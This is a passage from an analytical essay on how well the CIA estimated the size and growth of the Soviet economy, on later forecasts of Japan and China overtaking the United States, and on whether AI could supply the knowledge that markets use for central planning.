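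Some of the change came from better information. Noren credits Vladimir Treml and colleagues at Duke University, who reconstructed Soviet tables showing what each industry bought from the others. CIA analysts used these tables to improve the weights they gave each sector. The analysts also switched to later prices, which lowers measured growth through the index-number effect, though Noren thinks the reduction was slight.

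The revisions remove most of the slowdown that had impressed Washington in the 1960s. In 1967 the CIA reported that growth had fallen from about 6.5 percent a year in the late 1950s to about 4.5 percent in the early 1960s. In its final figures, growth was 5.2 percent a year in the 1950s and 4.8 percent in the early 1960s, though the bad harvest of 1963 still shows up. If the final figures are right, the analysts who explained a sudden loss of productivity growth in the 1960s were partly explaining an error in their own estimates for the 1950s. Khanin's estimates, however, imply that the fall was even larger than those analysts thought.

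### Moynihan's claim of a threefold error

The argument about size began among émigrés and critics of the CIA. The émigré economist Igor Birman thought Americans badly overrated Soviet living standards. In *Personal Consumption in the USSR and the USA* (1989), he put Soviet consumption per head at between a fifth and a quarter of the American level. The CIA had put it at 34 percent for 1976. In a 1990 essay, "How Small Is Soviet National Income?", the Swedish economist Anders Åslund put Soviet income per head at about a third of the American figure.

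Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York went much further, writing in 1991 that American intelligence had thought the Soviet economy roughly "three times as large as it turned out to be". He wanted to abolish the CIA. Newspapers soon repeated the number as fact.

The table gives some of the estimates Harrison lists for Soviet income per head as a percentage of the American level. The Penn World Table is a widely used international database, and Viktor Belkin was a Soviet economist.

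| Estimate | Year | Percent of American level |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, in dollars | 1989 | 57 |
| Soviet statistical office | 1988 | 55 |
| Penn World Table, version 4 | 1985 | 50 |
| CIA, in roubles | 1989 | 34 |
| Åslund | 1986 | 33 |
| Penn World Table, version 5.5 | 1985 | 30 |
| Belkin, higher figure | 1987 | 24 |
| Belkin, lower figure | 1987 | 12 |

The CIA's dollar figure was higher than the Soviet government's, though the Soviet figure leaves out many services. The Penn World Table cut its estimate for the same year from 50 percent in one edition to 30 percent in a later one.

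The CIA's usual figure, an average of its comparisons in dollars and in roubles, puts Soviet output per head at 44 percent of the American level. The Soviet Union had about 16 percent more people than the United States, so this makes its whole economy about half the size of the American one. If that estimate was three times too large, the true ratio was about 17 percent, or 15 percent per head. Only Belkin's lower figure is below that.

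Military spending gives another check on the size of the economy. The CIA put defence at roughly 15 percent of Soviet GNP. If it was about right on the cost of the armed forces but GNP was only a third of its estimate, the country was spending about 45 percent of its output on defence in peacetime. Some Soviet insiders believed something like that. Khanin (2020), in *Как американские экономисты не заметили советского слона* ("How American Economists Overlooked the Soviet Elephant"), mentions two estimates of 40 percent of national income from the 1960s, one of them by a colleague of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. But neither came with a method that anyone could check, and national income as the Soviets defined it was smaller than GNP, so the same spending would be a lower share of GNP.

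In Maddison's figures, GDP per head fell 32 percent between 1990 and 1992, so the country was much poorer by then. That decline doesn't show how much it had produced in 1985, and nothing else that happened after 1989 showed that the Soviet economy had "turned out" to be a third of its supposed size.

Even so, the CIA's figure was probably too high. Noren, who had worked on these estimates, thought realistic corrections might lower a ratio of 50 percent to 40 percent, but no further. Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, put the true ratio at no more than 30 percent. Maddison's figures imply about 37 percent in 1989. By these estimates, the CIA overstated the size of the Soviet economy by between a quarter and two-thirds.

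If Dulles had started from a ratio too high by the same proportions, correcting it would move his implied date from 1982 to 1988 on Noren's view, or to about 1996 on Wolf's. Lowering Soviet growth to the CIA's final estimate would move the date further than either correction.

Moynihan's claim about growth was weaker. He said that in 1979 he had seen Soviet growth coming to a halt, while the intelligence agencies "kept reporting that the economy was soaring". His article on the subject appeared in November 1979, but in June of that year the director of the CIA, Stansfield Turner, had already told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that a continued decline in Soviet growth was inevitable through most of the 1980s.

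### Why size was harder to measure than growth

Economists can measure Soviet growth by comparing Soviet steel with Soviet steel a year earlier, but to compare the economy's size with America's, they have to decide how much less a Soviet refrigerator is worth than an American one. CIA analysts bought Soviet goods and asked American manufacturers to appraise them. But they made some of their corrections for quality more or less arbitrarily, and they did not allow for the American shopper's wider choice and shorter queues. They warned readers that their Soviet-to-American ratios were an upper limit.

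Discounting every year's output by the same percentage for poor quality leaves the growth rate unchanged, so critics could not use growth figures to work out how large the discount should be. They relied on judgment and personal experience instead. Harrison describes a competition in which people trusted a figure more because it was lower, regardless of the evidence for it.

Goods that nobody wanted raise a similar problem. GNP in any country counts shoes that sit unsold in a warehouse, but in a market economy the factory that makes them eventually closes. *The CIA Vindicated* (The National Interest, 1995) reports that Henry Rowen, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council from 1981 to 1983, urged analysts to pay more attention to such output. Useless output distorts measured growth only if its share of GNP changes. If that share rose from 5 to 10 percent over ten years, useful output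 would grow about half a percentage point a year more slowly than measured GNP. That error would be small relative to growth in the 1950s but large in the early 1980s, when measured growth was 2 percent.

Some omissions instead lowered the CIA's estimate of the size of the Soviet economy. For example, the agency did not fully count the "second economy" of private and illegal trade.

Dikhanov argues that the choice between rouble and dollar prices can affect a comparison considerably more than false reporting or differences in quality. In the CIA's comparison for 1955, Soviet GNP was 53 percent of American GNP in dollars and 27 percent in roubles, with a geometric average of 38 percent. Roughly speaking, the dollar ratio compares how well each country could produce the Soviet mix of goods, which included many tanks and machine tools. The rouble ratio does the same for the American mix, which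 included cars and household appliances that were very expensive to make in the Soviet Union.

The dispute with Åslund therefore looks smaller than it sounded, because his figure of 33 percent was almost the same as the CIA's own published rouble figure of 34 percent.

Mixing methods could produce nonsensical comparisons even when no production figure was false. The CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987 listed West German GDP per head as $100 lower than East German, because one analyst had converted the East German figure at purchasing power parity and another had converted the West German figure at the market exchange rate of 1985, when the dollar was unusually strong. MacEachin points out in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* (1996) that another CIA handbook used one method for both countries that year and put West Germany 32 percent ahead.

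### What the reviewers concluded

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had trouble starting its review of how the CIA calculated Soviet GNP in roubles and as a share of American GNP. Mendelowitz (1990), in *Status of GAO's Review of Estimates of the Soviet Economy*, told senators that the CIA would not meet the auditors, hand over any critiques of its methods or name the experts who had written them. Refusing to cooperate was a poor way to defend figures whose main merit was supposed to be openness, although the agency had published a great deal about its methods.

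GAO's *Soviet Economy* (1991) recommended that the CIA give a range instead of a single number, explain how it reached that range, and collect new Soviet prices when it could. The advice was sound, but the Soviet Union dissolved three months later. GAO closed each recommendation as not implemented because the country no longer existed.

The House intelligence committee asked a panel of outside economists under James Millar to judge the CIA's economic analysis more broadly. The panel published its findings in *An Evaluation of the CIA's Analysis of Soviet Economic Performance, 1970-90* (Berkowitz, Berliner, Gregory et al., 1993). It called most of the CIA's reports on GNP and general economic developments through 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely". The panel found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the agency's annual public reports could think they described a booming economy.

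The panel criticized the comparisons of size much more strongly. It found the dollar estimates misleading and the averages of the dollar and rouble estimates meaningless, and it thought the estimates of military spending were based on little data. Its members came from the same small field as the CIA's analysts, but they criticized the numbers that Moynihan had attacked and praised the ones he had mostly ignored, which suggests that they were not simply protecting the agency.

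MacEachin's defence warrants more caution because he ran the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989. He reprinted extracts from 36 documents to show that the agency had reported economic decline and social trouble since the mid-1970s. One, from 1981, called the Soviet consumer economy "fourth class" by Western standards. He conceded that the CIA had almost certainly not allowed enough for poor quality, and that it should not have published a single ratio when the dollar and rouble figures were more than 25 points apart.

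Åslund argued that if Soviet GNP were growing by nearly 2 percent a year, Gorbachev's urgency would make no sense. MacEachin replied that GNP measures output, not whether anyone is better off, so an economy could grow 2 percent a year and still be in a dismal state. He is right about GNP, but he also concedes part of the critics' case, because most people who read that Soviet GNP was half the American level took that figure as a guide to how well the system worked.

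In *Intelligence Fiasco or Reasoned Accounting?* (1994), Abraham Becker of RAND reviewed the critics' case against the CIA's estimates and largely defended the estimates. He noted that some critics attacked the dollar ratio for hiding how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to make American goods, although the CIA published the rouble ratio to show this. Others complained that GNP both included too much and left out too much. But at a later conference on the CIA's work, Becker said that the specialists had paid too little attention to émigrés such as Birman.

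Maddison (1998), in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*, judged that the CIA's work had considerable merit, particularly its growth estimates. In his own data he combined the CIA's growth rates with a much lower estimate of the economy's size from a United Nations comparison. This is probably the best way to use the evidence.

Khanin writes that American research strongly influenced him when he was starting out, and that Russian historians still depend on it. But he thinks the Americans made two very large mistakes, about the capital stock and about the military. By his calculation, official statistics undervalued Soviet housing in 1985 by a factor of 2.35, and he thinks the rest of the capital stock was undervalued too. He published a book of such criticisms in 1993 and says that only Alec Nove responded.

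### Reported growth and night-time lights

Economists can now check official growth figures against satellite data, which nobody could do in Khanin's day. Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) compares the GDP that governments reported with brightness at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It uses Freedom House's ratings to measure how authoritarian each country was.

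Places usually get brighter at night as they get richer. If every government reported honestly, the same increase in light should go with about the same increase in reported GDP in dictatorships and democracies, after accounting for other differences. Martínez found that it went with a larger increase in more authoritarian countries. He estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 percent, so a country that grew 3 percent could report about 4 percent.

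Growth in autocracies may produce a different amount of light than growth in democracies. A new mine or steelworks, for example, may add less light per dollar of output than new suburbs do. Martínez controlled for many such differences, including the structure of the economy, and the result held. He also found that the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. It appeared mainly in countries that had become too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans, and so no longer had that reason to look poor. Differences in how much light growth produces can't easily explain this pattern, though the pattern doesn't rule out every unmeasured difference.

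The older satellites also could not detect further increases in light in the brightest city centres. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't show how much any particular government exaggerates.

The lights data begin just after the Soviet Union ended, so they can't settle the argument about its growth. Lights would also have missed poor quality, because a factory making shoes that nobody will wear gives off as much light as one making good shoes. But Khanin's figures allow a rough comparison, since he and the Soviet statistical office were measuring the same thing. From 1950 to 1987 the official growth rate was 6.6 percent and his was 3.8, an overstatement of about 74 percent. That is about twice Martínez's estimate for the most authoritarian governments of recent decades.

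## The Soviet lesson applied to Japan, East Asia and China since 1979

While critics of the CIA were arguing that the Soviet economy had been smaller than previously thought, other Americans were worrying that Japan would overtake them. Forecasters later turned to Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and then to China. Some extended the latest trend, as Samuelson had done. Others had learned from the Soviet case to expect a slowdown, and a few expected a collapse.

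### Japan's overtaking year

In 1973 Japan's GDP was 27 percent of America's. It had grown 8.9 percent a year over the previous decade, against 3.9 percent in the United States. According to *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman 1994), a simple projection of those rates had Japan passing the United States in income per head by 1985 and in total output by 1998. The overtaking formula gives about 2001 for total output with the same rounded figures. People took such projections very seriously. Ezra Vogel's influential *Japan as Number One* came out in 1979, six years after the fastest growth had ended.

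From 1973 to 1992, Japanese output per head grew 3 percent a year, down from 7.7 percent. When Krugman repeated the projection with the newer growth rates, the year in which Japan would overtake the United States moved from 1998 to 2047. The projected date had slipped 49 years in 19 years, much faster than Samuelson's dates for the Soviet Union.

Krugman suspected that even 2047 was too early. Japan grew only about 1 percent a year over the next quarter-century. In October 2026 the IMF forecast that India and Britain would pass Japan in 2027 and leave it with the world's sixth-largest GDP, according to 人民網's *「経済大国」の輝きに陰り 日本のGDP、2027年に世界6位へ転落か* (2026). The ranking uses GDP in dollars, so it also depends on the value of the yen.

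### Krugman's comparison of Singapore with the Soviet Union

Krugman wrote mainly about the four Asian "tigers": Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. He argued that they had grown much as the Soviet Union had in the 1950s, by adding workers, schooling and machines. Many writers thought instead that the tigers had found a better economic system.

Singapore was the extreme case, growing 8.5 percent a year from 1966 to 1990. Over that time the employed share of the population rose from 27 to 51 percent, and investment rose from 11 percent of output to more than 40 percent. In 1966 more than half the workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two-thirds had finished secondary school. A country can make such changes only once. The employed share cannot double again, and Krugman thought an investment share of 70 percent would be ridiculous.

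He illustrated the falling returns to added capital with an invented country that always invests 20 percent of its output. It grows 8 percent in the first year, but only 5 or 6 percent a year once capital per worker has doubled.

Krugman predicted from this that East Asia would probably keep growing faster than the West "for the next decade and beyond", but more slowly than before. *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth* (Felipe and McCombie, 2023), a survey of the controversy, summarizes him as predicting stagnation like the Soviet Union's. That overstates his forecast, though he invited the reading by calling Singapore the "economic twin" of Stalin's Soviet Union.

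### The dispute over Young's figures

Krugman took most of his numbers from Alwyn Young. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994), Young used census records to measure how many people worked, for how long and with what schooling. The table gives his estimates of average annual growth in percent, with the revised TFP figures he published in 1995. The estimates cover 1966 to 1990 or 1991, and those for South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming.

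| | Output | Capital | Labour | TFP, 1994 version | TFP, 1995 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 9.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Ofer's figure for Soviet TFP growth in the 1950s was also 1.6 percent, the same as South Korea's. The match is partly coincidence, because the two economists measured inputs differently. Still, these figures alone gave little reason to expect South Korea to become rich and the Soviet Union to stall.

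In *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, Hsieh (2002) checked Young's estimates against wages and returns on capital. If an economy becomes more efficient, somebody must earn more. If Singapore had grown only by accumulating capital, the return on that capital should have dropped steeply. Young's figures imply that it fell by about 3 percent of its level each year, but Hsieh found that it stayed roughly constant. His estimates of annual TFP growth were higher than Young's by more than two percentage points in Singapore and by one point in Taiwan, and about the same in South Korea and Hong Kong.

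*Growth Accounting with Misallocation* (Fernald and Neiman, 2010) explains most of the conflict between Young's and Hsieh's findings. Singapore's government gave some firms, many of them foreign, tax breaks and cheap capital, and they earned large profits that shrank over time. The interest rates and stock market returns Hsieh used mostly reflected what other firms paid for capital. After allowing for this, Fernald and Neiman estimate that technology in Singapore got slightly worse during the 1970s and 1980s, close to what Young had found. In the favoured firms, output grew nearly 10 percent a year while technology declined sharply.

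Felipe and McCombie think economists should give up this kind of accounting because it treats investment and new technology as separate causes of growth. Firms often invest because a new technology has made it worthwhile. They also describe an objection by Richard Nelson and Howard Pack, who argue much as Weitzman did against Bergson but add that new technology in East Asia probably saved mainly labour.

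### What happened to the tigers

Growth in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan averaged roughly 7 percent a year in the 1990s, 4 to 6 percent in the 2000s and 3 to 5 percent in the 2010s, so Krugman was right that it would slow. The 1997 financial crisis had already seemed to confirm his argument, but he himself said it had different causes.

The Soviet comparison was much less useful for predicting how rich these countries would become. Soviet growth faded while income per head was still well under half the American level, but the three tigers kept growing until they were rich. Past TFP growth was also a poor guide to which economies would stall. Singapore had the worst TFP growth in Young's table, yet its output per head is now higher than America's. Japan, which Krugman had praised for real gains in efficiency, stagnated.

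Trade may be part of the reason. In a theory by the economist Jaume Ventura, a small country that keeps adding machines shifts into industries that need more of them and exports the products. Its returns on capital then fall only slowly, because it can sell to the whole world. Fernald and Neiman, who discuss this theory, find evidence of such a shift in most of the tigers. The Soviet Union wanted to be self-sufficient, so it had much less opportunity to do this.

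Easterly and Fischer had also warned that other countries that grew mainly by adding capital and labor might stagnate as the Soviet Union had, although their comparison with Japan and South Korea gave a reason to doubt this.

### How long fast growth usually lasts

A forecaster can also ask how often fast growth continues, whatever its causes. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3, where zero would mean that past growth gave no information and 1 that fast growers always stayed ahead in the same proportion. The four Asian tigers and Botswana created much of the impression that some countries simply grow fast, and without those five the correlation was half as large.

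Bad policy or poor schooling could not easily explain why growth changed so much, because these features of a country change little between decades (the correlation from one decade to the next was 0.6 to 0.9). Luck explained part of the change in growth. When a country's export prices rose relative to its import prices by enough to add 1 percent of GDP a year, growth rose by about 0.85 percentage points.

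Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, two of the same economists, later applied the finding to China in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). They found that the correlation between countries' growth rates in neighbouring decades was 0.34 to 0.36 from the 1950s to the 1990s, and 0.24 between the 1990s and the 2000s. Over a gap of two decades, it was 0.15 in one comparison and slightly below zero in the other. Countries that have grown unusually fast therefore tend to slow towards the average of about 2 percent a year per head, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

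In its simplest form, their equation for the 2000s is

growth in the next decade = 2.3 percent + 0.205 × growth in the last decade.

Chinese output per head had grown 9.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, so the equation gave a forecast of 2.3 + 2.0 = 4.3 percent. A version that allowed for catch-up growth in poor countries gave 5.0 percent from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3 percent from 2023 to 2033. Pritchett and Summers also found that booms fade more slowly than slumps, but the forecast that allowed for this was still only about 5 percent.

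Most forecasters in those years expected faster growth. The OECD projected growth of 6.6 percent a year per head until 2030, and the World Bank and a Chinese government institute projected 7.1 percent per worker for 2016 to 2020. The economist Robert Fogel predicted in 2010 that Chinese GDP would reach $123 trillion by 2040. Pritchett and Summers expected it to be about $21 trillion in 2033, at 2013 prices and exchange rates.

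By official figures, Chinese output per head grew between 5 and 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2023. Pritchett and Summers's forecast was closer than the OECD's for the whole decade. For the first five years, though, the IMF's forecast of 6.5 percent was almost exactly right, and the forecast based on regression to the mean was too low. The pandemic contributed to the slower growth later in the decade. If China's government exaggerates growth as much as Luis Martínez's study of night-time lights suggests the most authoritarian governments do, the true rate was nearer 4 percent, and even Pritchett and Summers's forecast was too high.

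The method would have worked reasonably well for Japan. In 1973, a forecaster would have compared Japan's growth of 7.7 percent per head with a world average of 2 percent. Assuming that a third of the gap would last gives a forecast of 3.9 percent, and actual growth was 3 percent. But the equation cannot identify which countries will be exceptions, and Pritchett and Summers say their analysis does not imply that a sharp slowdown in China is inevitable.

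### When China passes the United States

To compare Chinese and American GDP, one can convert yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate or use purchasing power parity (PPP), which accounts for the lower cost of things like haircuts and apartments in China. Brilliant Maps' *11 Maps Showing How China's GDP Growth Since 1990 Compares* (2025) puts China's 2025 GDP at $20 trillion by the first method and $40 trillion by the second.

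China's economy has already overtaken that of the United States when measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), but estimates of the date keep changing. In April 2014, new price data indicated that China would move ahead by the end of that year, about five years earlier than the IMF had predicted (ChinaFile, *Will China's Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?*, 2014). Frankel's *Europe, the US, and China* (2026) gives the date as 2017.

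Krugman had also made a PPP forecast, in 1994. He started from a World Bank estimate that China's economy was 40 percent as large as America's, and assumed that America would grow 2.5 percent a year. He calculated that by 2010 China's economy would be a third larger than America's if it grew 10 percent a year, and 82 percent as large if it grew 7 percent, which he considered more realistic. By official figures, China grew about 10 percent a year until 2010, so his 7 percent was far too low. Yet if his 7 percent path is extended, China overtakes America in about 2015, close to when it did. Later price surveys showed that the 40 percent estimate had been much too high, which nearly offset the low growth rate.

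China's economy has not overtaken that of the United States at market exchange rates. The table lists forecasts of when it would, including several by the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR), a London consultancy. The last forecast is by a group called BRICS+ Thinking and appears in Anadolu's *World's largest economies*, published in December 2026. Anadolu does not name the measure, but it is presumably GDP at market exchange rates, since China already leads at PPP.

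| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Overtaking year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Goldman Sachs | about 2040 | 37 |
| 2007 | Goldman Sachs | 2027 | 20 |
| 2020 | CEBR | 2028 | 8 |
| 2021 | CEBR | 2030 | 9 |
| 2022 | Goldman Sachs | about 2035 | 13 |
| 2022 | CEBR | 2036 | 14 |
| 2026 | BRICS+ Thinking | by 2050 | up to 24 |

The forecast dates moved earlier while China was booming, and again in 2020, when China got through the first year of the pandemic better than the United States. They moved later once China's growth slowed. Forecasters seem to have been following recent growth, much as they did with the Soviet Union and Japan.

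Some forecasters now expect that Chinese GDP will never catch up with American GDP at market exchange rates. The German article *BIP-Vergleich zeigt* (2026) reports new forecasts of this kind and names currencies and AI as reasons. The BRICS+ Thinking projection puts Chinese GDP at $46.9 trillion in 2050, which requires growth of about 3.5 percent a year from $20 trillion in 2025. American GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so on this projection China would be ahead in 2050 only if American GDP grew by less than 1.8 percent a year.

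Chinese GDP fell from about three-quarters of American GDP in 2021 to about two-thirds in 2025 at market exchange rates, although China's real growth was faster. This is possible because

growth in dollars ≈ real growth + inflation + change in the currency's value.

If China's economy grows 5 percent in real terms while its prices fall 1 percent and the yuan loses 2 percent against the dollar, its GDP in dollars rises only 2 percent. If the United States grows 2.5 percent with 3 percent inflation, its GDP rises 5.5 percent, and the gap widens. Anyone forecasting the year China's GDP in dollars will overtake that of the United States therefore has to predict inflation and the exchange rate, as well as the real growth that Samuelson predicted.

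Economists also disagree about which measure to use. Krugman argued in 2026 that PPP is the right one for comparing countries' power, and China leads by that measure. Frankel prefers market exchange rates, because two governments competing to put a naval base on a Pacific island would be bidding dollars against yuan. PPP is more useful for comparing living standards or how much two economies produce.

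### Forecasts of Chinese collapse

In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that the Communist Party would fall within about ten years. Near the end of that period, he moved the date to 2012. His case relied heavily on bad loans and loss-making state firms. Those problems were real, but the government could move bad debts off the banks' books, and the economy was growing fast enough to make old losses small by comparison.

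Krugman also became much gloomier than he had been in 1994. In a *New York Times* column in July 2013, he argued that China was running out of surplus peasants and could no longer rely on investment to keep growing. He wrote that the only question was how bad the crash would be. His diagnosis resembled Allen's account of the Soviet Union after 1970. Chinese growth did slow, but by official figures it stayed above 6 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Like the CIA when it made its forecast about Soviet oil, Krugman recognized a serious problem without knowing how much the government could do about it, or for how long.

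### China as a test of planning

China did have a command economy from the 1950s until its leaders turned towards markets in 1978. The economist Gregory Chow found no technical progress between 1952 and 1980. Estimates of technical progress after the reforms are about 3 percent a year, according to a summary that Felipe and McCombie cite. Because the same party ruled throughout, comparing the two periods is better than comparing China with America, but the comparison is still rough. Chow left out 1958 to 1969 because he considered those years abnormal, and so excluded the Great Leap Forward, the worst disaster of Chinese planning. Krugman also pointed out that some of the later gains were recovery from the chaos of Mao's last years.

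Since the reforms, most Chinese firms have bought and sold at market prices, and many compete with foreign companies. The state still owns the largest banks and many big firms, and steers investment towards industries it favours. Pritchett and Summers thought this much official discretion, under an authoritarian government, made a sudden drop in growth more likely. But Chinese planners can look up the market price of steel or a machine tool, which Gosplan could not. China's rise and later slowdown are therefore weak evidence about whether central planning can outgrow markets.

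## Can AI replace the knowledge that markets use? Claims and evidence, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Jack Ma, a co-founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicted that the planned economy "will become increasingly big" because with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". The Cosmos Institute's critical 2026 essay, *AI won’t fix central planning*, quotes the remark. Ma was making an early version of the claim that AI can supply the knowledge Hayek thought only decentralized decisions could use.

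### How strong the claims are

Ma was confident that planning would grow, but said only that data "may" reveal the knowledge that markets use. Harari was just as cautious in 2018, when he wrote that AI "might" help centralized systems. Both seem to have had governments in mind.

Martin Sandbu makes a bolder claim in a *Financial Times* article of August 2026. In the extract that INDEP reprints, he writes that a socialist planned economy was "never remotely realistic — until now", but he says only that AI "could" serve such an economy if it fulfils at least "a portion of the promises made for it". In another passage, which Streetwise Professor quotes, he says AI promises to predict who wants what, and who can make it at what cost, "better than market prices could ever summarise".

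AI companies do not all agree. In July 2026, Thinking Machines wrote that central planning fails because useful knowledge is tacit, local, short-lived and private, "not because of insufficient intelligence". DBx (2026) quotes the statement from a *Wall Street Journal* report on the blog Cafe Hayek.

None of these statements gives a growth rate or an overtaking year, so they will be much harder to score than Samuelson's chart.

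### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig's 2025 chapter is more useful because it specifies when AI would favour central control. Their conclusions depend on the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do.

In the simplest version of their model, a headquarters and two local managers run two cafés. They first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and finally they bargain over the proceeds. If the bargaining fails, whoever owns a café keeps it. A manager who owns her café can therefore still earn something from her effort without headquarters, which gives her a reason to work harder.

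Her reward for a little extra effort is

⅓ × (its value if all three cooperate) + ⅙ × (its value if only she and headquarters cooperate) + ½ × (its value if she works alone).

The fractions come from the Shapley value, which gives each of the three people the average of what they add to the business across every order in which they could join.

Let *v* be the value of her extra effort when she and headquarters run one café. Running both cafés together multiplies that value by λ, the gain from coordination. Working alone in a café she owns, she gets only a fraction of it, α. The first term in the formula is the same whoever owns the cafés. The other two come to λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns them, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers do. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

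λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to work hard when it owns both cafés, so central ownership is then better overall. Coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable if she could get a fifth of the value working alone, and more than 2.5 times as valuable if she could get half.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection by assuming that a café is worth nothing without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot pass on. Headquarters now gains nothing from owning the second café when that café's manager is absent, so λ no longer affects the comparison. The managers should own the cafés however large the gains from coordination would have been.

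AI changes this by turning the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own. Hayek's shopkeeper might have known which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that Walmart's analysts can now learn this kind of detail from checkout data. Once knowledge can be transferred, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. AI has made central ownership worth considering, but the gains from coordination still have to be large enough.

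The second effect of AI is on how much headquarters can process. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, if headquarters can handle ten cafés, coordination has to make effort 12 times as valuable before this condition favours central ownership. The threshold falls to 2.4 times if headquarters can handle fifty cafés, and to 1.2 times if it can handle all of them.

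The fall from twelve to 1.2 probably overstates the value of extra capacity. In the model, if headquarters owns a café but cannot process its information, the café gains nothing from working with headquarters, whereas a real chain would let the manager run it. The model also assumes that coordinating two cafés raises the value of effort by the same factor as coordinating a hundred, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede is a strong assumption. Finally, it assumes that nobody lies, so the knowledge that AI writes down is always true.

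The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. It does not say how much larger or how soon.

### When local decisions would still win

Some exceptions follow from the formula. Central ownership loses its advantage where branches gain little from coordination or a manager could do nearly as well alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list cases where the knowledge might stay local. People may remain better than AI at reading faces, handling rare situations that appear in no data, and judging unusual tastes. Markets and battlefields can require faster reactions than a distant computer can send, and rovers on Mars have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Laws may also require a human pilot or judge.

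They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but they think local control may do better during turbulent periods. This concession is awkward because Hayek thought the economic problem was mainly how to adapt to change.

Goldfarb accepts much of the model but points out that knowledge can also move the other way, out of headquarters. A café chain's manual already tells the manager how to make the coffee. The knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, is often at headquarters. If AI can copy it, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would have less reason to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention this possibility but think large gains from coordination would usually outweigh it.

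The model cannot settle this disagreement, because AI could raise both α and λ. AI that helps headquarters coordinate raises λ, while AI that helps a manager work alone raises α. In the condition, α has three times the weight of λ. If λ rises from 1.5 to 2 while α rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the chain no longer meets the condition.

### Evidence from firms

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence concerns earlier computer systems. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain built a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder said. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central buyers came to decide what each store stocked.

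Industries have also become more concentrated. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40 percent. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown, mainly in sales rather than staff.

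These trends fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Much of the change in retailing happened before modern AI existed. Large firms can better afford computers, so some of the spending may be a result of size rather than a cause of it. A large firm can also leave many decisions to its branches, so concentration is a poor measure of who decides. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research the question of whether firms that adopt AI move decisions to the centre.

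Studies of AI in use show that it can transfer knowledge within a company, though not clearly to headquarters. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The workers resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The assistant had apparently captured some of the best workers' knowledge. The company owned the system, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model assumes, but the workers on the spot used the knowledge.

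Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also cites "suggestive" evidence that Shopify, an online shop platform, helped more people from under-represented groups start businesses. He notes that AI spread quickly, with 40 percent of American adults under 65 having used generative AI by late 2024.

But many small firms can depend on a few large ones. A shop owner who asks an AI what to stock makes the decision locally, with advice from a model that a large company trained. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worried about this dependence in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He pointed out that Alphabet and Microsoft were leading the development of AI and were already in the business of centralizing information, and he thought a large share of humanity might get its information from the same model. Goldfarb answers that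 competing developers and open models would limit the large firms' power. Both are discussing AI centralization in the hands of a few large firms, which could happen without any firm or government planning an economy.

### Knowledge that comes from exchange

Acemoglu was much less impressed by the idea of an AI state planner. He argued that Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as using it, and that no language model could handle what Hayek described as knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".

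The Cosmos Institute's essay develops this objection with the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. People wanted it partly because they could see and use it. Even a perfect record of existing preferences would omit those that form only once a product is on sale.

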